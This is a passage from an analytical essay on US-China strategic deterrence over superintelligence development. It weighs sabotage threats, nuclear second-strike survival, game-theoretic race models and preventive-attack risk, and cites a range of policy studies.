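| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the US develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar | – | about 70% |
| China will attack US AI development and delay it by at least six months | China expects disempowerment | about 60% |
| The US will back down rather than risk a third world war | both claims above are true | about 60% |

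Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that the whole sequence happens and slows AI development by at least six months, possibly much longer. He describes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each estimate already assumes the earlier claims are true.

The 70 per cent concerns what China will expect, which may differ from what would happen. Delaney counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or if the country is no longer a great power. A Chinese government that feared only that the country would lose its great-power status would therefore count towards the 70 per cent, but it might be far less willing to risk war than one that feared for its survival.

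The 60 per cent estimate for Chinese attacks combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do so effectively. If China ordered a determined campaign of sabotage that delayed American progress by only three months, the claim would be false by Delaney's definition. It would also be false if the American government found the threat so believable that it stopped before China attacked. Because a successful deterrent would make the claim false, the estimate is a poor measure of the threat's credibility.

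The last of the three estimates, 60 per cent, is the closest to a judgement about resolve. Delaney thinks the United States would strongly prefer to avoid a major war, and that a determined China could substantially damage the American AI programme without using nuclear weapons. So although the three estimates multiply to a low overall probability, he expects China to get its way more often than not once it has attacked effectively.

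Readers of Delaney's original post disagreed with him in both directions. One put the chance of Chinese fear at about 90 per cent, an American retreat at 70 per cent, low-level Chinese sabotage at 95 per cent and a direct Chinese strike at only 20 per cent. Those figures multiply to about 60 per cent for the argument with low-level sabotage and about 13 per cent with direct strikes. Another reader was much more sceptical that ageing party officials would believe in such an outlandish danger confidently enough to start a war over it. None of these numbers comes from data, but they show how much the argument's likelihood depends on the kind of sabotage.

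### Would the laggard's nuclear weapons still protect it?

The strongest reason to doubt that success would let the leader subordinate the laggard is Fearon's argument, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. To conquer a nuclear-armed rival safely, the leader would need either to disarm it in a surprise attack or to build an almost perfect defence against its weapons. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

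A disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

Two other specialists, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, made a similar case in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that said it was completely certain it had found all of China's nuclear weapons.

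Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The laggard could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. If the leader built a flawless missile shield, the laggard could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's country, as traffickers do drugs, or release them from undersea drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. None of these measures would require AGI.

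Fearon also objects to debates that let people credit AGI with any power physics allows. He has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, but he suspects that nuclear deterrence would then be far from the world's biggest problem.

If Fearon is right, the laggard would keep its independence after the leader succeeded. In the earlier example, its critical risk would then be only 15 per cent, well below the leader's 29. It could also wait. A state with a reliable arsenal can save its nuclear threat until the leader demands something vital, so it does not have to risk war over a data centre.

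A leading power could also subordinate a country without conquest or nuclear blackmail. Mueller notes that AGI's advocates expect it to provide tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could bring a whole population round to one view, and expects more distrust and division instead. Even division might frighten a government that relies on controlling information. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading power that combines propaganda with deniable attacks on industry and a long series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are a poor defence against that strategy and no defence against an AI that has escaped human control, a danger on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

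In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) challenges Fearon on his own terms, arguing that nuclear arsenals have survived mainly because they cost so much to neutralise. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. By the mid-2030s, however, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the state that leads in AI, because so much of the cost comes from design, testing and paperwork. That state could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survived its first strike.

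The arithmetic is less alarming than it looks. In Pimpale's example, AI reverses the advantage by making interceptors a hundred times cheaper, at $100,000 each. If they became only ten times cheaper, an interceptor would still cost as much as the missile. And because orbiting interceptors have to be spread around the whole planet, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost over $160 million. Lower costs also do not solve Fearon's problems of smuggled weapons and of an attack that nobody can test beforehand.

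Pimpale's case is stronger if the leader gains years of progress before the laggard can respond. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities grow too quickly for rivals to react, could change her assessment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that an arsenal mainly gives a country more time, which is useful only if the country can develop its own AI. For that reason, it predicts that China will keep its deterrent, and it describes Russia as being in much greater danger. The subordination premise may therefore be weakest for China, the country most of the literature focuses on.

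### One arsenal, two opposite effects

If the laggard's nuclear weapons will still be reliable after the leader succeeds, the laggard is dangerous to provoke but has less reason to stop the leader's project. If the weapons are about to become useless, the laggard has a strong reason to stop the project, but the weaker they already are, the less the leader has to fear from a war.

Goldstein and Salib present a similar dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, but if AGI undermines it, countries will take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to strike back.

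The earlier numbers show how the balance of resolve changes. In the last row of this table, the laggard's arsenal has already decayed so far that the leader would lose 20 in a war instead of 100.

| Laggard's arsenal now | After the leader succeeds | Laggard's critical risk | Leader's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Still reliable | 15% | about 29% |
| Reliable | Useless | 60% | about 29% |
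| Badly weakened | Useless | 60% | about 67% |

The laggard is more resolved only when it has a reliable arsenal now and sees a large enough chance of losing it. On these numbers, a chance of roughly 30 per cent that the arsenal will become useless would bring the laggard level with the leader, and any higher chance would put it ahead. The laggard's threat could therefore be believable even if Fearon is right about what AGI will do, provided that the laggard's leaders are worried enough that he is wrong.

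The laggard may have only a short time to make its threat. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if the laggard acts before the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. But at that stage, the laggard has the least evidence that its deterrent will fail. While it waits for better evidence, its arsenal and its opportunities for sabotage may shrink.

The laggard's best argument would also be awkward to make. To convince the leader that it was desperate, the laggard would have to admit that it expected its nuclear deterrent to stop working, which governments usually try hard to hide.

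The laggard could also protect its deterrent by building more launchers, concealing more weapons or letting more officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened states might install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, or threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile at home. Some of these measures are expensive and others are horrifying, but none involves attacking a nuclear power. If the laggard thinks they would keep its deterrent alive, it has less to lose by letting the leader finish, and its resolve falls again.

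*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, calls the deterrence calculus volatile because the stakes and the uncertainty are both immense. The table supports this, since a new report on submarine tracking could change which side was more resolved even though neither government had changed its aims.

### Why attack a leader you expect to catch?

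A laggard that expects to build superintelligence soon after the leader has little reason to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI because they expect China to use it better. Beijing would then want to steal American research, which sabotage would destroy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

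Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons why the gap may stay small in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump, as they did from 2022 to 2025, when China was only about six months behind. China could also steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wildeford and Delaney think it very likely could do so, given security at the time.

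Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes the same point and adds that stealing weights is arguably sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage. That definition seems too broad, because theft leaves the leader's project running. A government willing to steal weights may also be unwilling to bomb a data center.

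China's limited computing power is a better reason to doubt that it could keep up by copying. As Delaney notes, China might have the same models as the United States and still be unable to compete, because it has fewer chips to run them on. If AI systems do the research, a country that can run ten times as many has roughly ten times as many researchers, although they won't necessarily make discoveries ten times as fast.

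For now, the gap is months and Chinese companies still learn from American models, so China can hope to follow closely, which makes a Chinese attack less believable. The threat would become more believable if a recursion began and China could neither copy the results nor run them at scale. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. If it took weeks, China might lose its chance to attack while it still hoped to catch up.

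Russia has no comparable hope of catching up. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia also has a far larger nuclear arsenal than China, so if a threat's believability depends on stakes and means, Russia's threat of sabotage is more believable than China's. But Russia trails two countries, and stopping the American project would do it little good if China then finished first.

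## What the leader would lose by stopping

What the United States would lose by stopping depends on what Chinese laboratories do next. A shopkeeper who starts closing on Sundays will lose customers if the shop across the road stays open, but may lose none if both shops close. The premise that the leader has only an advantage at stake overlooks this. It assumes that once the United States gives up its project, China feels safe again and the two countries carry on roughly as before.

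### The price of a halt

The leader would most obviously lose its lead. If the United States is six months ahead, a twelve-month American halt would put China six months ahead, provided Chinese companies kept up their pace. They might not, because they learn partly from American models and would soon have no new ones to learn from. If both countries stopped, the United States would keep the same lead.

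The leader would also give up expected gains. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that some estimates put the worldwide rewards of AI as high as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Those figures overstate the cost of a halt because they cover AI in general, and companies would still earn money from existing models while work on the next generation was paused. A halt would also only delay the benefits of superintelligence, unless someone else built it first. Companies that had already built data centres to train larger models would lose money soonest.

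The loss of standing with allies is harder to estimate. If the United States retreated under threat, governments that rely on its protection might conclude that it would also give way over Taiwan. But they might also be relieved if they feared that the project would escape human control. Delaney suggests that the United States could present a halt as a response to its own safety worries, which would look less like submission. He also warns that hawks could prevail by calling any compromise weak, even if a negotiated settlement served the country better.

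The leader's largest possible loss is its safety. If China carried on and built superintelligence first, the United States would face the subordination that Chinese leaders are supposed to fear, and in the earlier example that prospect was enough to make the leader the more resolved side. In RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). People may be bolder in an exercise than in a crisis that endangers their own cities, but the result fits the idea that American resolve depends on what officials think would happen if the United States came second.

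Delaney gives two reasons to expect less resolve. Dominating the world through AI is not a priority for the American public, and a future in which both countries survive as major powers would satisfy most American aims. This argument is weaker if American leaders behave as offensive realists expect and seek as much power as they can get because no amount makes them feel secure. It also depends on both countries surviving as major powers, which a halt by the United States alone would not guarantee.

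### Stopping alone and stopping together

Let c be the chance, in the leader's eyes, that the laggard will carry on after a halt and subordinate it. On the scale from the earlier example, yielding is then worth −60c to the leader, and its critical risk is

(40 + 60c) / 140.

A leader that puts the chance at 50 per cent has a critical risk of 50 per cent. Its critical risk equals the laggard's 60 per cent when it puts the chance at about 73 per cent. The leader can therefore stand to lose much more than an advantage and still be less resolved than the laggard.

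The kind of halt also affects what the laggard hopes to gain. In the earlier example, the laggard wanted only to stop the leader's project. Suppose it instead plans to finish its own project afterwards and, like the leader, expects to gain 40 from finishing first. Both sides then face the same outcomes: 40 for finishing first, −60 for finishing second and −100 for war. Both have a critical risk of about 71 per cent, so neither has the advantage.

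If the laggard offers to stop as well, it gives up its hope of winning, and its critical risk falls by about 11 points to 60 per cent. The leader no longer has to fear subordination, so its critical risk falls by about 43 points to 29 per cent. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the leader will always lose more resolve than the laggard if both sides dread finishing second at least as much as they would like to finish first. A laggard that wants its threat to work therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits on its own project.

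Delaney thinks China would probably accept them. A government frightened enough to attack American data centres should also be willing to slow its own work if the Americans slow theirs. Sabotaging the Americans while racing ahead would probably make them escalate. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues instead that China knows it is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend, and in the hardware to run them, so it gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up (NIPP 2026).

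Both views could be right at different times. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would want only the Americans to stop, while one that expected to lose for good might settle for any agreement that stopped the American project.

Countries would also need a way to verify that an agreement was being kept. NIPP calls it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. The objection is only partly convincing, because chip factories and large computing facilities are much harder to hide than better algorithms.

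Delaney says the stability of any standoff depends on such checks, because a side that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break the agreement first. Tan finds that monitoring could help while AGI is still distant, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind can spend time on safety. Near the end, however, even perfect monitoring could increase the danger, because a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

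### Why neither side slows down first

Two governments can both want a slowdown and still fail to get one. Abraham and colleagues model this with two identical countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline approach to AGI and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get the larger reward, but the other will still benefit from using the technology.

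Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose that coming first is worth 50 and coming second is worth 10. Two countries moving at the same speed have equal chances of coming first, and a country that accelerates alone is certain to win. The added danger from an AGI built in a hurry reduces the value of the outcome by 15 for each country.

| | The other country is careful | The other country accelerates |
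|---|---|---|
| This country is careful | 30 | −5 |
| This country accelerates | 35 | 15 |

Each country is better off accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and get 15 each, when both could have had 30 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

If the added danger rises from 15 to 25, a country that accelerates alone gets 25, less than the 30 it would get if both were careful. An agreement to be careful can now hold, because neither side gains by breaking it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, since it would get 5 by doing so and −15 by being careful alone.

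In this model, even the careful approach leads to AGI, so the model describes a slower race rather than a halt. The countries are also identical, so they cannot differ in resolve. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of games about the race by adding dangers that build up over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. It likewise finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

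### If halting costs as much as an attack

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, the RAND researchers who called the threat of sabotage coercive, also doubt that it would deter. In their 2025 critique, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that halting would involve "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the leader loses its programme either way.

The objection follows from the way deterrence works. Let s be the chance that sabotage ends the project, and let X be the harm that an attack does beyond ending it. Going ahead is worth (1 − s)W + s(Y − X) to the leader, and halting is worth Y. The leader will therefore go ahead as long as

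s < (W − Y) / (W − Y + X).

If an attack does no extra harm, X is zero, the fraction equals one, and the leader should go ahead unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even with a 95 per cent chance of losing the project, going ahead is better than giving it up. If the gain from success is 40 and X is 10, an attack would deter the leader only if the chance of sabotage was above 80 per cent. If the attack also led to nuclear war, X would be 100 and the threshold would fall to the familiar 29 per cent.

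The leader might even lose less from sabotage than from a halt. A cyberattack could set the project back by six months, while an agreement to stop might have no end date. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that such an attack would not do enough damage to deter a determined rival.

This reasoning implies that the leader might ignore a threat it fully believed, not that the laggard is bluffing. A laggard that can keep breaking the project doesn't need the leader to stop willingly.

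Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. They want states to tie threats to the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that the leader has a reason to choose safer ones. A leader that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it also refused inspections and negotiations, its rivals would have clearer evidence of hostile intentions and a better justification for harsher measures.

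The reply is persuasive about the size of the demand. Suppose the leader would gain 40 from a recursion and 25 from a slower method that humans supervise. It loses only 15 by switching to the slower method, and its critical risk falls from about 29 to about 11 per cent. A threat that would not stop the whole project might still change how the leader carries it out.

But the slower method is worth 25 only if the laggard keeps to it too. If Chinese companies start a recursion while American ones refrain, the leader is back where it would be after a one-sided halt. Under the narrower demand, each side still needs a way to check what the other's AI systems are doing inside the data centre, which is harder to observe than whether the data centre is switched on.

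Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that a standoff based on such threats would become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's progress with near-paranoia and could easily misread it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since proposed that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He still wants the United States to keep investing, as one of the four parts of his strategy, so that it does not fall decisively behind.

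Mazarr can combine restraint with continued development because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give either country absolute dominance. If he is right, the laggard risks less by letting the leader continue and the leader by pausing, which makes a contest of resolve over one decisive project less likely.

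Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Such defences would make second place less frightening and so lower the leader's critical risk in a dispute over halting. A better-protected leader might therefore be readier to compromise.

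### The suicide region

Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI gives the bleakest account of one-sided restraint. In the model, two governments may both deploy AGI even though each expects its own deployment to do it more harm than good, because each thinks letting the other deploy first would be even worse. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

The model has five quantities. V is the value of a safe AGI, and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. D is the harm to each side if it isn't, I is the cost of deploying it, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the side in second place. The first side to deploy gets

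(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected harm from an unsafe AGI, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a government compares going first with going second. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

A government that compared deploying with nobody deploying would set a higher bar. It would go ahead only if its own payoff was above zero, which requires V to be greater than

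[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

The suicide region lies between the two thresholds. Suppose that an AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, an unsafe one harms each side by 10, deployment costs 1 and second place is worth nothing. The thresholds are then 2 and 12. If a safe AGI is worth 8, the side that deploys first can expect to lose 2 and the other side 5, so each wants to go first. Doubling the harm to 20 raises the upper threshold to 22 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without discouraging either side from deploying.

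Distrust makes the race even worse. If each government thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 30 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 3 to 5. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

Small changes to the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing make surprisingly little difference, even though that assumption gets most of the attention. The table varies only the share that goes to second place and keeps the other numbers from the example.

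| Share for second place | Going first beats going second if V is above | Deploying beats nobody deploying if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| about 45% | 22 | 22 |

If second place receives a quarter of the prize, the region moves up and widens slightly. It disappears only when the share reaches about 45 per cent, nearly an equal split. A government could therefore still feel compelled to deploy even if losing the race would leave it with a fair amount of wealth.

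The result depends more on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this side waits. If a safe AGI is worth 8, each government gets zero when both wait, which is better than losing 2 by rushing. They rush only because neither expects the other to hold back. The suicide region is in effect a model of one-sided restraint, and a verified mutual halt would remove it because neither government would have to compare deploying with waiting while its rival deploys.

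The cancellation also requires that the danger be the same whichever power deploys, and that the harm fall equally on both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the broader idea that a single winner could safely use AGI for any purpose. Solving the control problem removes only one danger, and others, including catastrophic misuse, could arise long after the first AGI. The paper also argues that one country's behaviour affects how likely its adversary is to race. If so, Washington can't treat Chinese acceleration as fixed when it chooses its own pace.

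Tan's model does not support the claim that the laggard is more resolved, because its two players are identical. If coming second means subordination, both players have the same reason to fear it. The model also does not imply that the leader would risk nuclear war no matter how likely it was. By halting, the United States would probably avoid a war over its own AGI, though it might still face a Chinese one.

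The model also leaves out sabotage. Its players can only deploy or come second, but a real laggard might avoid second place by sabotaging the leader's project instead of rushing to deploy its own.

### Who is likelier to attack?

Most of the arguments so far concern what each side would be willing to do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how likely a preventive attack is. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and consider the political consequences.

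Their framework has four variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes them from RAND's published version of the study:

- the kind of power shift that a government expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

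A power shift creates the most pressure if it is large, fast and hard to reverse. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, other countries may feel they still have time to catch up.

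The next two variables concern the attack. A government has little reason to bomb a data centre if the rival can replace it in months, or if the likely response is a general war that would cause the ruin the attack was meant to prevent. For this reason, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AGI development across many protected data centres, so that no attacker can stop it by hitting a few. That advice conflicts with the MAIM proposal to leave data centres unfortified.

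The last variable explains why trust matters even when neither side wants a war. A government can tolerate a large shift in power if it expects to live safely beside a stronger rival, but it has less to lose by fighting early if it expects an attack or endless extortion.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. Their main findings are that the probability of war is low in absolute terms and that an attack seems more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but refers to "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war" in the comparison.

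The low probability is plausible because so many conditions must be met at once. Leaders must believe that the shift will be decisive and permanent, that their enemies will exploit it, that force can stop it, and that they can avoid a general war. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers who have no concrete evidence or experience of such a shift are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war. Clark concludes from the study that teaching governments how powerful AI could become may make them more likely to attack.

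Other writers are less reassuring. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that published assessments of the likelihood of preventive conflict differ dramatically. Even if war is unlikely, there could still be a good deal of hacking.

The framework suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a laggard. Before AGI exists, the laggard has to guess how much power AGI will bring, and it has to attack a leader whose nuclear forces are intact. Once the leader has AGI, it knows far more about what it would lose by sharing it. It may also be better able to find and disable a rival project and to defend itself against retaliation.

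These are differences in knowledge, capability and cost as much as in resolve. Suppose the leader has a critical risk of 29 per cent and can disable a Chinese project at a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. The laggard has a critical risk of 60 per cent but can stop the American project only with missile strikes that carry a 65 per cent risk. The leader attacks and the laggard doesn't, although the laggard would accept about twice as much risk.

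The timing also differs. A laggard's threat matters most while the leader is still building AGI, whereas an attack to preserve a monopoly comes after someone has built it. So a finding that the leader is more likely than the laggard to attack at the later stage doesn't show that it has more resolve at the earlier one.

The study counts more heavily against the claim that the laggard's threat is credible, because a threat without a workable plan of attack is not very credible, even from a desperate laggard. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies, in effect, that the attacker needn't hit hundreds, because computing power is currently concentrated in a few places. If Delaney is right, the laggard's threat is credible now but will become less so as the leader spreads out and protects its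 data centres.

The comparison between the two kinds of attack also gives the laggard a new reason to worry. If a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker, a laggard that lets the leader finish may soon have its own AI project attacked. A Chinese government that accepted this part of Burdette and Demelash's analysis would see future conflict as harder to avoid, which is one of the conditions they give for attacking early.

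## What each side threatens and which side defends the status quo

Even a government with a great deal at stake can fail to make a believable threat if carrying it out would do the government no good. The laggard's threat to sabotage the leader's project is a threat of denial, while the leader's threat to retaliate for sabotage is a threat of punishment. The leader may also threaten denial to protect its lead, by cutting off the laggard's chips or sabotaging its data centres in turn. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so at least the threat to cut off chips is credible.

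### Why denial takes less resolve than punishment

If its warning fails, the laggard has much more reason to act on it than the leader would in the same position. A laggard whose warning is ignored still faces subordination, and sabotage could remove that danger. The leader decides whether to retaliate only after its project has been wrecked, when retaliation won't repair the damage and may start a war.

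On the earlier scale, where nuclear war is −100, a laggard that rated subordination at −60 would accept up to a 60 per cent risk of war to carry out sabotage that was sure to work. Suppose the sabotage destroys the leader's project and leaves the leader at 0, and that retaliating is worth 5 to the leader because it satisfies voters and may discourage other attackers. The leader would then accept a risk of 5/105, or about 5 per cent, although it would have accepted a 29 per cent risk to keep the project.

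The leader can close much of this gap by retaliating in a way that also benefits it. If punishment persuaded the laggard to leave a rebuilt project alone, the leader would recover its expected gain of 40, and its tolerance for risk would return to about 29 per cent. The leader could also strike the laggard's own AI project. If it expected the laggard to overtake and subordinate it after the sabotage, its position would be worth −60. Destroying the laggard's project would bring that back to 0, so the leader would accept a risk of up to 60 per cent, as much as the laggard. A threat to strike Chinese data centres in revenge is therefore more believable than a threat to strike Chinese ports, because it would also deny China the means to overtake the leader.

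Leading theorists of conventional deterrence also regard denial as inherently more reliable than punishment, according to the Australian navy's Sea Power Centre (2025). One reason, according to *Beyond deterrence* (2023), is that a state can use exercises to demonstrate its ability to deny, but can't easily prove that it will be willing to punish afterwards.

These arguments apply less well to sabotage than to a minefield, because sabotage requires a state to attack another country rather than lay mines and wait. The laggard has a good motive to carry out its threat, but it would have a hard time proving that it can. If it showed off its best cyberattack in an exercise, the leader would repair the weakness that made the attack possible.

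Weighing gains against losses is also a poor way to predict how a government will react to an attack on its own territory. "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, draws a rough line at the national border. Everyone assumes that a state will defend its homeland, but it has to work to persuade others that it will fight abroad. Schelling remarks that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had rechecked the calculations first. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would probably provoke a similar reaction, but a corrupted training run probably would not. The leader's threat to retaliate is therefore most believable when the sabotage is most violent.

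Hendrycks and Khoja use the difference between denial and punishment to answer critics who compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction. They write that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state sabotages an AI project because the project is dangerous, so the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who attacked it. The comparison with Iran leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

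### If sabotage only buys time

The laggard's advantage depends on sabotage working, and MIRI doubts that it would work for long. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to the last good copy. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread among different kinds of chips held by different companies, and operators could stop it by cutting the power. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles and drones, and because such attacks are overt, the leader might doubt that the laggard would dare to launch them.

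MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both projects without stopping either. MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

The effect on the laggard's resolve is easy to calculate. Let s be the chance that sabotage removes the danger for good, and suppose that the laggard still faces subordination if it fails. The laggard will carry out its threat as long as the risk of war is below

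s(W − Y) / [s(W − Y) + (Y − D)].

With certain success, this is the ordinary critical risk. The table uses the laggard's earlier payoffs of 0, −60 and −100.

| Chance that sabotage removes the danger | Highest risk of war the laggard would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | about 43% |
| 25% | about 27% |
| 10% | about 13% |

If the laggard's chance of stopping the leader's project is below about 27 per cent, it will tolerate less risk of war than a leader whose critical risk is 29 per cent. Its threat may still be credible, because the methods least likely to stop a project are often also the least likely to start a war. The laggard would launch a cyberattack with even a 10 per cent chance of success if the risk of war were 2 per cent.

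The leader might believe the threat and still carry on, so MIRI treats potency as a separate condition for deterrence, which requires the threatened harm to outweigh the expected gain. MIRI expects that the threat of a delay alone would not meet this condition, although a cautious government might hesitate to spend heavily on a project that its rival would probably damage.

MIRI expects the laggard to make up the shortfall by threatening targets unrelated to AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues already list as an option. But the laggard would then be threatening punishment instead of denial, and would face the same problem as the leader. If China blacked out American cities and the American AI project continued, China would still face subordination, and the risk of war would be higher.

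Delay is worth more to a laggard that can use the time. A laggard six months behind can catch up if sabotage delays the leader by six months. One that can't catch up would have to keep attacking. If each attack delayed the leader's project by six months, holding it back for five years would take ten attacks. If each attack carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the combined risk would be about 18 per cent, which a laggard with a critical risk of 60 per cent would accept if the campaign was likely enough to work. Meanwhile, the leader would learn to protect itself, and the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would make each attack less effective.

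The objection is strongest against tampering with software, because developers can restore a model from a backup. They can't restore a chip factory that way, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But a blockade would not switch off the chips the leader already had, so it might come too late to stop a recursion.

### Why stopping a project is harder than preventing one

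Schelling argued that a threat meant to preserve a situation (deterrence) is usually easier to believe than a threat meant to change it (compellence). A driver who parks across a road only has to stay there, and anyone who wants to get past must decide whether to crash into him. Another driver who wants to frighten him into moving has to approach too fast to stop. Researchers who have compared past threats also find that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence.

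Compellence requires a deadline, a clear idea of how much compliance is enough, and some assurance that further demands won't follow. Suppose Beijing told Washington to stop automating AI research. American officials would want to know by when, and whether AI systems that help human researchers write code would count. They would also ask what would stop Beijing from demanding a halt to ordinary model training next year.

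A threat to do something terrible is also hard to use for compellence, because the target may not believe it until the threatener acts, and by then the damage is done. Schelling therefore thought that compellence often requires a harm that the threatener can bear to keep inflicting until the target complies. A campaign of small cyberattacks fits that description much better than a missile strike.

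The laggard's threat can shift from deterrence toward compellence even if its aims stay the same. A threat meant to keep the leader from starting a recursion is deterrence. Once the recursion is running, the laggard has to make the leader stop, and Schelling observed that a threat against something already under way has some of the character of compellence.

### Two baselines for the status quo

The leader and the laggard may disagree about which of them wants to change the status quo. American companies now train models on American soil under American law, so if the status quo is defined by activity, the laggard's demand that they stop is compellence. But if it is defined by power, the status quo is that neither country can dominate the other, which the leader is about to change and the laggard is trying to preserve.

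The RAND researchers and MAIM's defenders disagree about which side is coercive largely because they use different baselines. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) judge by what each state is doing, while Hendrycks and Khoja judge by what would happen to the balance of power.

| Threat | Measured by activity | Measured by power |
|---|---|---|
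| The laggard will sabotage the leader's project | Compellence: stop lawful work | Deterrence: preserve the balance |
| The leader will retaliate for sabotage | Deterrence: leave lawful work alone | Protection for a bid to end the balance |
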